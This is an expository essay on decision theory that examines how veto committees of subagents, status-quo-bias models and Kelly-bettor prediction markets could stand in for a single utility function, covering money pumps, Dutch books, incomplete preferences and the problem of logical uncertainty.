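# Betting markets and collections of subagents as alternatives to the utility function

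## What a utility function does, and what would have to replace it

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with what it wants and believes. The agent is usually a person but can be anything that weighs options and acts on one. In the standard model, the agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent also assigns a probability to each outcome under each option. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

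Several rival models do without a single utility function. One describes the agent as a committee of subagents (parts with beliefs, goals or bids of their own), any of which can veto a change. Others describe it as a betting market whose prices are its beliefs, as an auction for the right to act, or as a coalition that bargains over how to decide. Whether any of these could replace the utility function depends on what the utility function does, which is less obvious than it looks from the arithmetic.

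### Preferences and their axioms

Decision theorists start with comparisons between options and assign numbers later. The basic comparison is the weak preference relation, which holds when an agent finds one option at least as good as another. If the agent finds B at least as good as A but doesn't find A at least as good as B, it strictly prefers B. If it finds each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on this relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out, along with the main objections to each.

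Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. The agent must therefore prefer A, prefer B, or consider them equally good, and cannot leave them unranked. Bales, Cohen and Handfield give an example of incomplete preferences in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Someone is choosing between bowling and a picnic and has no preference. Then the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. If the two outings had been exactly equally good, the increase would make the person prefer bowling, but plenty of people would still be undecided. Such preferences are incomplete because some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equally good, so a slight improvement to one of them does not decide the choice.

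Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

Independence concerns gambles, which decision theorists call lotteries. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and we mix each with the same third option, C, in the same proportion, say by tossing a coin that gives C on tails. The agent should still find the mixture containing B at least as good, because the two mixtures differ only where A and B differ. The French economist Maurice Allais found in the 1950s that many people violate Independence. In a version of his example, people choose between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. Offered a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars or a 33% chance of 2,500, many of the same people choose the chance at 2,500.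 The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars removed from both options, so Independence requires the same choice each time.

Continuity requires that, for any bad, middling and good option, the agent finds some lottery between the bad and good options exactly as good as the middling one. People object to this when the bad option is death and the good one is ten dollars. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

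### From comparisons to numbers

With a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to rank them, and any numbers that preserve the ranking will serve as utilities. But averaging these numbers doesn't give a meaningful ranking of gambles. A fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 leaves the order of the outcomes the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 to 3.

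Lotteries fix the scale. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and ask what chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam as the losing ticket) would make a lottery exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If the answer is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees that this procedure gives consistent answers for exactly those agents who obey the four axioms. For such an agent there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that, for any two lotteries $L$ and $M$,

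$$L \text{ is at least as good as } M \iff \sum_k p_k\,u(O_k) \;\ge\; \sum_k q_k\,u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the chances that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $O_k$. The converse holds too, so an agent that breaks even one axiom has no such function.

The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so the theorem gives no way to compare two agents' utilities. Two travellers can both score Cardiff at 1 even if one has always longed to go there and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Adding up the utilities of several subagents therefore requires an exchange rate between their scales, which the theorem doesn't provide.

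Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences. In his theory, the agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely, and Savage's axioms extend this idea so that the preferences determine a single probability function along with a utility function. This requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones such as an act that brings a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

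### The money pump

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can end up worse off by its own standards. The best-known form of this coherence argument is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets his example in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. Contract B is an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars, and contract C is an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth accepting 500 dollars less pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large. For 20 dollars a trade, the dean swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The candidate was glad to make every trade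 but ends up with the original contract and 60 dollars poorer.

A candidate who foresaw this would avoid it. Knowing that taking B would lead to buying A back, the candidate would take C and stop there. So Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for 20 dollars. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if the candidate refuses that too, A for C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C. Refusing the middle offer would therefore leave them with C, and they prefer B to C, so they would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave them with B, and they prefer A less 20 dollars to B. So the candidate pays 20 dollars at the start to keep A, even though refusing every offer would have let them keep it for free.

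This is a good argument against cyclic preferences, but it assumes that what is rational at each point depends only on the options still open from there. A path-dependent agent, whose choices also depend on how it reached its present situation, does not fit that assumption. The argument also falls well short of establishing a utility function, because the other axioms need their own arguments. Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* corrects how people in AI safety have often presented the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links axioms to a formula and does not mention exploitation. The claim that violators lose out rests on separate arguments, whose assumptions one can reject. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also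 assume completeness, so their success depends on whether an agent may leave gaps in its preferences.

"Losing out" here covers two failings. An agent can be open to draining, meaning that someone can get it to pay for what it could have kept for nothing. It can also pass up a sure gain by following a dominated strategy, a plan that is sure to do worse than another available plan by the agent's own preferences. Being drained is one way of following a dominated strategy, but there are others. For example, an agent that refuses every trade can't be drained by the dean, but it will also turn down a free raise.

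Gustafsson describes a subtler case, in which the candidate with cyclic preferences starts with A, can choose freely among the three contracts, and will end up paying for whichever one it picks. If it finishes with C less 20 dollars, it is still better off by its own preferences, since it likes that more than the A it began with. But it could have had C at full pay. Gustafsson does not treat this as proof of irrationality, because even agents with impeccable preferences can finish with less than was available when the series of offers is infinite. Others hold rational agents to a stricter standard. A proof that some unusual agent is safe from money pumps therefore does not show that it collects every available gain.

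### Bets whose prices are probabilities

A parallel argument applies to beliefs. Suppose a share pays one dollar if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. According to the philosopher Hajek, having a degree of belief of one half in heads corresponds to valuing this share at 50 cents. The price at which an agent is equally willing to buy or sell the share can then be read as the agent's probability of heads, which is why a market can stand in for a set of beliefs.

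A Dutch book is a set of bets, bought or sold at the agent's own prices, that guarantees the agent a net loss. Suppose an agent prices "Smith wins the election" at 40 cents, "Jones wins" at 30 cents, and "Smith or Jones wins" at 60 cents. A bookmaker sells the agent the two single-candidate shares for 70 cents and buys the combined share from it for 60. If Smith or Jones wins, the agent collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. If anyone else wins, neither side pays anything, so the agent loses ten cents in every case. If the combined share were priced at 80 cents, the bookmaker would make the opposite trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a similar set of bets for violations of each axiom of probability. For example, an agent that sells a share in a logical truth for 90 cents is certain to owe a dollar. Conversely, no Dutch book can be made against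 prices that obey the axioms, given some care about which bets count.

How much this proves about rational belief is debatable. The agent can refuse to bet, and a confused bookmaker who took the wrong side of every trade would give it a sure profit. It can also be hard to tell whether a set of bets guarantees a loss. One commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered a bookmaker who sells *n* shares at one dollar each, where each share pays *n* + 1 dollars if its own combination of three conditions holds. The bookmaker is sure to lose exactly when at least one of the combinations must come true, and nobody knows a method that can check this quickly in every case. The argument also places no constraint on preferences, so an agent can have flawless probabilities and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

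### Three jobs

People who say that an agent "has" a utility function may mean any of three things.

People who say an agent has a utility function may mean that the function summarises the agent's behaviour. Economists who favour "revealed preference" treat preferences as just patterns of choice. On that reading, preferences are automatically complete, since the agent always ends up choosing something. But the candidate in the dean's office looks consistent again if "contract A, having just turned down C" counts as a different outcome from plain contract A. With no limit on such relabelling, as Gustafsson notes, every sequence of choices counts as consistent, so checking for consistency is useless as a test.

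They may instead mean that a rational agent's preferences ought to fit a utility function, whether or not anyone's do. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. On that view, an agent may have no judgement about some pair of options, so completeness needs a defence. Bales and colleagues also argue that this requirement is too demanding, because there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a finite agent can carry out only finitely many computations, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

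Or they may mean that something inside the agent calculates a utility for each option and picks the option with the highest. The theorem doesn't support this claim. It shows that an observer can represent certain agents as maximising expected utility, and it would hold equally for an agent that acted from habit. Economists have gone back and forth on this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences recounts how Vilfredo Pareto gave up on measuring pleasure and made preference the basic notion of the social sciences. The economists who followed him in the 1930s went further and rejected cardinal utility, but still took preferences to be real mental evaluations.

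A replacement can do well at one of these jobs and badly at another. A market of internal bettors might accurately describe how a reasoner works even if the reasoner's choices match those of a single utility maximiser. We would then learn something about the mechanism but nothing new about the behaviour. Modelling a household as a committee with vetoes might predict very well which trades it will refuse, but still give the household poor advice if the vetoes block gains that every member would welcome.

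Theorists have looked for replacements anyway, for two reasons. First, agents face options they cannot rank. A single utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a real number, and any two real numbers are either equal or in order. Some theorists use several utility functions at once. Second, the usual probability axioms require certainty about every logical truth, but agents face logical facts they cannot compute, such as a distant digit of pi.

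## Committees with vetoes, and markets that have no utility function

An agent that can't rank two options still has to respond when someone offers to swap one for the other. In *Why Subagents?*, a 2019 essay on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth suggested that such an agent keeps what it already has. He argued that wherever we would normally model something as a utility maximiser, we could instead use a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. His main example was a market. The mathematics behind the idea is much older than the essay and in places goes further.

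### Two subagents and a pizza

Wentworth's agent chooses among four pizzas. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and it prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either one alone. It won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent agent would make either swap if it were free.

As with the choice between bowling and a picnic, no utility function can represent this gap. We can still number the pizzas so that each of the agent's preferences runs from a lower number to a higher one, for example cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. But swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom would work just as well, and either way the numbers imply a preference between the two that the agent doesn't have.

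Now suppose two subagents are in charge, one that cares only about pepperoni and one that cares only about mushrooms. Each gives a pizza 1 if it has the right topping and 0 if it doesn't. With the pepperoni subagent's score written first, cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1) and both is (1, 1). The committee makes a swap only if neither score falls, so it will trade cheese for anything and either single topping for both. The pepperoni subagent vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushroom, which would lower its score from 1 to 0, and the mushroom subagent vetoes the reverse. These are exactly the original agent's choices. Adding ten cents to the offer makes no difference, provided each subagent would rather have its topping than ten cents.

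This committee is safe from money pumps. No swap it accepts lowers any subagent's utility, so no series of swaps can leave a subagent worse off. Ending up with the original pizza and less money would leave any subagent that cares about money worse off, so the committee's swaps can never lead there. An agent that treated unranked options as interchangeable might swap pepperoni for mushroom, and then mushroom for pepperoni less a dollar. The committee keeps its pepperoni because the pepperoni subagent vetoes the first swap.

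### How many subagents it takes

Any finite set of options has a committee like this, as long as the agent's preferences are acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads back to where it began. (Wentworth counts the agent as preferring C to A whenever a chain of preferences leads from A up to C.)

The committee has two subagents for each pair of options, x and y, that the agent does not rank. Each subagent has a list of all the options, from worst to best, that respects every preference the agent has. Its utility for an option is the option's position on the list. One subagent's list puts x above y, and the other's puts y above x. Both lists must exist, because putting x above y could cause a contradiction only if the agent already preferred y to x, and the same reasoning applies in reverse. If the agent prefers one option to another, every subagent does too. If it has no preference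 between them, at least two subagents disagree, so at least one vetoes the swap in each direction.

Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller proved the general version of this result, for orderings of any set, in 1941, as Candeal (2023) recounts in *A characterization of two-agent Pareto representable orderings*. The smallest number of subagents that can represent the preferences is called their order dimension. For the pizza agent it is two, since a single subagent would rank every pair of options. Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that with four or more options, the dimension is at most half the number of options. Candeal uses this to show that two subagents are always enough for up to five options, and gives a case with six options that needs three.

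That case amounts to a menu of six pizzas, each with one or two toppings chosen from pepperoni, mushroom and olives. The agent prefers each two-topping pizza to either of its toppings alone, and ranks no other pairs. It doesn't rank pepperoni alone against mushroom-with-olives, so at least one subagent must put pepperoni alone higher. For the same reason, some subagent must put mushroom alone above pepperoni-with-olives, and some subagent must put olives alone above pepperoni-with-mushroom. If there are only two subagents, one of them has to do this for two toppings, say pepperoni and mushroom. That subagent puts pepperoni above mushroom-with-olives, which it can't put below mushroom. It also puts mushroom above pepperoni-with-olives, which it can't put below pepperoni. It would then have to rank pepperoni above itself, so two subagents aren't enough.

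Longer menus built on this pattern need ever more subagents. One commenter on Wentworth's essay worried that an agent with preferences over whole worlds would need more subagents than there are atoms, unless the order dimension grows very slowly, because the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it. Another commenter replied that human preferences aren't a random sample of possible orderings, because people care about a few broad features of the world. Someone torn between saving lives and preserving beauty might be unable to rank countless pairs of outcomes, and two subagents would still account for all of them. That seems right, and it suggests that the model could be informative when a very small committee describes somebody's choices over thousands of options, since the existence of some committee is no surprise.

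With infinitely many options, the number of subagents may be infinite too. Real-valued utility functions also can't represent every complete ranking. Suppose, for example, that an agent ranks outcomes by one continuous quantity and uses a second only to break ties. Candeal notes that no real-valued utility function can represent this ranking, and adding a second subagent doesn't help.

### Adding gambles

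So far the agent has only swapped one certain thing for another, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about lotteries. Economists tried removing completeness from it long before Wentworth wrote. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a parallel theory for agents who leave some lotteries unranked. Aumann saw nothing irrational in someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed, and can't say exactly where the preference changes.

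Such an agent still has a utility function of a sort. Whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. But one lottery can also have the higher expected utility when the agent has no preference between the two. Aumann's function is therefore a weak utility function for gambles, and like the numbers for the pizzas, it doesn't show where the agent lacks a preference.

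Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recovered the gaps by using a set of utility functions, $\mathcal{U}$, in place of one. For any lotteries $p$ and $q$,

$$p \text{ is at least as good as } q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The agent ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$ if and only if $p$'s expected utility is at least as high as $q$'s under every utility function in the set. If $p$ has the higher expected utility under some functions and $q$ under others, the agent has no preference between them. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set exists when the preferences satisfy the usual axioms other than completeness and the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as a finite list of prizes or all sums of money from zero to a million dollars. *Expected multi-utility representations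 of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives further representations of this kind for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes.

This is the veto committee with expected utilities in place of fixed scores. A coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom gives each pizza subagent an expected score of 1/2. The committee would swap plain cheese for the coin toss, but not pepperoni, because the pepperoni subagent's score would fall from 1 to 1/2.

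Wentworth's essay covers only outcomes that are known with certainty. He conjectured that any system that wastes nothing under uncertainty, even one with path-dependent choices, can be represented as a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers, which update their probabilities on evidence and then maximise expected utility. He called this a wide-open problem, but Dubra and colleagues had already solved part of it by proving that the committee exists when the probabilities are given and the preferences don't depend on history. Their theorem assumes the Independence axiom, however, whereas Wentworth wanted to derive the committee from the fact that nobody can exploit the system.

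The subagents might also disagree about probabilities. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) describes representations with several utility functions and one probability function, with several probability functions and one utility function, and with several of each. The proof it cites for the last version covers only a finite set of prizes. In that version, an agent with two utility functions and two probability functions approves a change only if it passes under all four combinations. This is a stricter test than a committee of Alice and Bob would apply, each using their own tastes and forecasts, because no member combines Alice's tastes with Bob's forecasts. These theorems describe a fixed set of preferences, so the path-dependent part of Wentworth's conjecture remains open.

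### Choosing with nothing in hand

The rule of keeping what you have doesn't apply when an agent has nothing. A commenter asked Wentworth which pizza his agent would take if it had neither and was offered pepperoni or mushroom. He replied that the preferences don't determine this, and that the answer depends on how the agent works internally.

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, had already proposed a fuller theory that includes the standard model as a special case. Their agent judges options by several criteria. It gives up what it has only for something better on every criterion, and if several options qualify, it chooses among them using an overall ranking. When there is no status quo, it uses only the overall ranking. Such an agent might always pick mushroom pizza when it starts with nothing, yet refuse to give up a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one.

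This weakens Wentworth's claim that the pizza committee has no hidden preference between pepperoni and mushroom. The claim is true of the committee as he builds it, but an agent with a definite preference for mushroom could refuse exactly the same swaps, so refusals alone don't show that a preference is missing. To find out, we would have to watch the agent choose from scratch.

*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2014) presents a later model in which the agent has one utility function throughout, but its current holding restricts which options it will consider. Its choices are consistent while its holding stays the same, and can change freely when the holding changes. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) studied a weaker requirement, that the agent never end up with something worse than a reference option, such as whatever it chose at the previous stage. They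 applied this requirement to both individuals and groups. For a group, requiring that nobody end up worse off than before is the veto rule.

### Hidden state

Wentworth reduces path dependence to missing preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences conflict if the states are just cities, but not if "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" are different states. The traveller's route is then hidden state, an internal variable that affects later choices but isn't part of the visible situation. Nobody can swap one past route for another, so the traveller has no preference between the two versions of New York. This preference is missing in the same way as the one between pepperoni and mushroom, and the same construction gives a committee for the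 longer list of states.

Markets are Wentworth's most important case. He argues that a market generally has no utility function, because its decisions depend on how wealth is divided among its traders. The market can't choose that division as it chooses what to buy, because any trader who stood to lose wealth would refuse. In a follow-up essay, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he recalls that he began by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. Markets are very hard to exploit, and a loose reading of the coherence arguments suggests that they must therefore be maximising something.

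### Alice and Bob sell mushrooms

A market with two traders is enough to show this. Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms. If a trader owns $p$ peppers and $m$ mushrooms, the utilities are

$$U_{\text{Alice}} = \log_{10} p + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} m, \qquad U_{\text{Bob}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} p + \log_{10} m.$$

Together they own 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. An outsider offers to double their peppers to 120,000 in exchange for half their mushrooms, which would leave them with 10,000.

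Suppose Alice owns everything. Doubling her peppers adds $\log_{10} 2$, or about 0.30, to her utility, and halving her mushrooms subtracts about 0.15, so the market accepts the offer. If Bob owns everything instead, he gains 0.15 from the peppers and loses 0.30 from the mushrooms, so the market refuses. The total stock and the offer are the same in both cases. No utility function over total holdings can match both decisions, because it would have to rank 120,000 peppers with 10,000 mushrooms both above and below 60,000 peppers with 20,000 mushrooms.

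Now suppose that Alice and Bob are equally wealthy. After trading with each other, Alice has 40,000 peppers and about 6,700 mushrooms, while Bob has 20,000 peppers and about 13,300 mushrooms. Both now value a mushroom at three peppers. When the outsider makes the same offer, they can't divide the new stock without making at least one of them worse off. If Alice gets just enough to stay as well off as before, the best division for Bob gives her about 66,800 peppers and 2,400 mushrooms. Bob still ends up about 0.03 worse off, so he vetoes the deal. The opposite offer, which would halve the peppers and double the mushrooms, fails because Alice would lose. The market therefore turns down both offers, just as the pizza agent refuses to swap in either direction.

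If Alice had 60% of the wealth, they could divide the new stock so that both gained, and the market would take the extra peppers. That makes the market path-dependent. Suppose Alice and Bob start the week equally wealthy, disagree about whether it will rain, and bet on it. If it rains and Alice wins enough, the market will accept an offer on Friday that it refused on Monday, even though the total stock hasn't changed.

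In this example, anyone who knows the total stock and the price of a pepper can work out how wealth is divided. A pepper sells for a sixth of a mushroom if Bob owns everything, a third if he and Alice are equally wealthy, and two thirds if Alice owns everything. Wentworth makes a similar point in reply to a commenter. A variable is internal in his sense if the system can't choose it in a trade, whether or not outsiders can observe it.

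When a market accepts an offer, the vetoes may not determine who sells or how the sellers split the money. If someone offers 5,000 dollars for five shares of Apple, the shares could come from many combinations of owners, and those owners could split the money in many ways. Requiring everyone to trade at a single price reduces the number of possible outcomes. The split matters later because it changes who is wealthy when the next offer comes.

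Alice and Bob also turn down some offers they would accept if they could make binding agreements to share future gains. Wentworth later decided that capable subagents would make such agreements, which would remove many of the vetoes.

### When a market does act like one person

Some markets do behave like a single utility maximiser. Economists call this imaginary person a representative agent. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 when total demand depends only on total wealth and not on how people divide it. Let $v_i(\pi, w_i)$ be the highest utility that person $i$ can reach at prices $\pi$ with wealth $w_i$. Gorman's condition is that, on a suitable scale for each person's utility,

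$$v_i(\pi, w_i) = a_i(\pi) + b(\pi)\,w_i,$$

where $a_i$ can differ from person to person but $b$ must be the same for everyone. In practice this means that everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way. People may have different basic needs, but moving a dollar from one person to another must leave total purchases unchanged.

Alice and Bob fail this test, because Alice spends two thirds of any extra dollar on peppers and Bob spends one third. If Bob had Alice's tastes, the pair would accept the outsider's peppers no matter how they divided their wealth. It is hard to think of a real market that would pass, since rich and poor would have to spend an extra dollar the same way.

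If the division of wealth is fixed, the market has a representative agent again, but only for some purposes. If Alice always has a fraction $s$ of the total wealth, she and Bob together spend $(1+s)/3$ of it on peppers. A single consumer with utility $\frac{1+s}{3}\log p + \frac{2-s}{3}\log m$ would spend the same amount. But when Alice and Bob are equally wealthy, this consumer is indifferent to doubling the peppers and halving the mushrooms, while Alice and Bob refuse. The representative agent correctly predicts what the market buys at a given price, but not whether the market accepts a bulk offer.

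### What the committee tells us about the inside

Wentworth thinks his argument gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain many subagents that negotiate over what to do. He would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would show something closer to several optimisers with different goals than to a single optimiser. A commenter objected that if, as the theorem implies, any acyclic preferences can be represented as a committee, calling someone a committee means only that their preferences are acyclic.

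Wentworth answered that acyclicity is already a strong constraint. He compared it to the fact that moving an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy by every route. Most mathematically possible fields don't have this property, just as most possible patterns of choice contain cycles.

However, hidden state makes the constraint much weaker. If we count "contract A after three trades" as a different state from "contract A at the start", even the candidate in the dean's office can be described as a committee. Wentworth's distinction between what a system can and can't trade somewhat limits this relabelling. But it is a real test only if we apply it before looking at the choices, with a short list of hidden variables such as the traders' wealth.

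Even when the committee model fits, an agent's choices may not reveal who is on the committee. Candeal gives an ordering of four options that two different committees produce. In everyday terms, suppose an agent prefers tea and cake together to either one alone, but can't compare tea with cake, or any of these options with going for a walk. One possible committee has a subagent that likes the walk best and prefers tea to cake, and another that likes the walk least and prefers cake to tea. The other possible committee is the same, except that each subagent's preference between tea and cake is reversed. Both committees accept and refuse the same swaps.

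Gambles can sometimes distinguish the two committees. Suppose each can trade its tea for a coin toss between cake and a walk. In the committee where the walk-hater prefers tea to cake, that subagent vetoes the trade whatever the odds, because it likes tea better than either prize. The other committee accepts if utilities are simply positions on each subagent's list. But gambles can't show how many subagents there are. Adding a subagent whose utility is the average of two others' doesn't change the committee's choices, because the average can't fall unless at least one of those two utilities falls.

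The utility functions might not belong to separate subagents. In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (2025), Mandler traces incomplete preferences to a person who considers several utility functions reasonable and can't decide between them. Suppose someone has 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms and takes both Alice's and Bob's utility functions seriously. Alice's values a pepper at two mushrooms, and Bob's values it at half a mushroom. This person will give up a pepper only for about two mushrooms or more, and a mushroom only for about two peppers or more. At exchange rates in between, they refuse to trade in either direction, as a committee would, but the cause is one person's uncertainty about what matters.

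A single utility function can produce the same refusals if switching has a cost. *Costly switching from a status quo* analyses an agent that picks the option with the highest utility after subtracting a switching cost, which can depend on what the agent has and what it would switch to. When it considers one swap at a time, such an agent can copy any finite veto committee if it has a weak utility function, a switching cost of zero for swaps the committee would approve, and a prohibitively high switching cost for all others.

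The copying doesn't work in reverse. With the right costs, an agent might move from A to B, then from B to C, but refuse to move directly from A to C. A committee can't do this, because if no subagent loses in moving from A to B or from B to C, none loses in moving from A to C. Such an agent therefore doesn't fit the veto model unless we add hidden state.

Wentworth also conjectures that evolution will rarely produce committee-like behaviour without real subagents. He argues that if natural selection adjusts a system made of subagents with vetoes, every version will avoid cycles, whereas most changes to other kinds of system would introduce waste. But systems with switching costs have the same advantage. As long as the costs are never negative, such a system switches only when its utility rises, so it can't cycle however evolution adjusts its utilities and costs.

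The vetoes also prevent cycles, which subagents without vetoes can easily produce. Suppose three subagents decide by majority, and their rankings are A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A brain that settled its internal disagreements this way would have the same cyclic preferences as the candidate in the dean's office, and the dean could take its money in the same way.

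## Beliefs as market prices: how logical induction works

When Alice and Bob bet on the rain, the winner gained wealth, and with it more influence over which offers their market would accept. In a market that trades only bets, the price of a bet serves as the market's probability. If the traders size their bets in a certain way, the shift of wealth after each payout moves the price exactly as evidence should move a belief.

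### Wealth as a prior

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved this for traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's wealth to stake on a favourable bet. Staking everything gives the highest expected profit, but a single loss then leaves the bettor with nothing. The Kelly criterion instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. With probability 1, a bettor who uses it will be richer in the long run than an otherwise identical bettor who doesn't.

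Suppose a share pays one dollar if some event happens, and its price is $p_m$. A Kelly trader who gives the event a higher probability, $p$, spends a fraction $(p-p_m)/(1-p_m)$ of their wealth on shares. A trader who gives it a lower probability bets a fraction $(p_m-p)/p_m$ of their wealth on the event not happening. The market is in equilibrium when both sides want the same number of shares.

Say that Carol and Dan have 60 dollars each. Carol gives the event a probability of 0.8 and Dan gives it 0.4. At a price of 60 cents, Carol spends half her wealth, 30 dollars, on 50 shares. Dan stakes a third of his, 20 dollars, on the opposite side at 40 cents a share, which also comes to 50 shares. The two orders match, so the price is 0.6. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that the equilibrium price is always the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth:

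$$p_m = \sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

where $w_i$ is trader $i$'s share of the total wealth.

If the event happens, Carol ends up with 80 dollars and Dan with 40, so their shares of the wealth are now 2/3 and 1/3. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers if we treat Carol's and Dan's opinions as two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of one half. Carol's hypothesis gave the event a probability of 0.8, and the average over both was 0.6, so the posterior probability of her hypothesis is

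$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If the event doesn't happen, Carol has 30 dollars and Dan has 90. Carol's share of the money again matches Bayes' rule, since 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.4 is 1/4. Suppose they now bet on a second event of the same kind, and neither has changed their mind. The market's probability will still change, with a price of about 67 cents if the first event happened and 50 cents if it didn't.

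Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 such traders, each with a fixed, randomly chosen belief, who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half. The price closely followed the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened so far. In one run the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest traders by then had beliefs close to 2/3. The division of wealth in this market stores the evidence from past rounds. It is the same kind of hidden state that left Alice and Bob's pepper market without a utility function.

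The market also does well when no trader's belief is right. We can score a forecaster by adding up $\ln(1/q)$ over all the rounds, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so that a lower score is better. If the market's total is $L$ and trader $i$'s is $L_i$, then

$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

for every trader, where $w_i$ is the trader's starting share of the wealth. The proof takes one line. After any number of rounds, trader $i$ holds a fraction $w_i e^{L-L_i}$ of the total wealth, and nobody can hold more than all of it. With 100 equally wealthy traders, the market's total is therefore at most about 4.6 worse than the best trader's, however many rounds they play, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

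This depends on how the traders bet. When the simulated traders staked a fifth of what the Kelly criterion recommends, the price stayed volatile and followed an average of past outcomes in which each outcome's weight fell by about 4% per round.

### The trouble with theorems

Carol and Dan can disagree about an event because neither of them has seen it yet. Suppose they bet instead on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If it is, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The probability axioms require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit isn't a 7, they must be certain of that instead. So if Carol and Dan both obey the axioms, they already agree on a price of 0 or 1 and have nothing to bet on.

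Letting beliefs break the axioms doesn't solve the problem. The Kelly market treats each event separately, so it doesn't connect the price of a sentence to the prices of sentences that follow from it. It also needs bets to pay out, and a bet on a mathematical conjecture might not pay out for centuries, or ever.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Good suggested a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited abilities. In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman defined the ideal that such a reasoner might approach with unlimited time to think. It gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and when two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities.

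Savage, who had derived probabilities from preferences in 1954, raised the difficulty himself in 1967. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) begins with his example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that took the cost of thinking into account.

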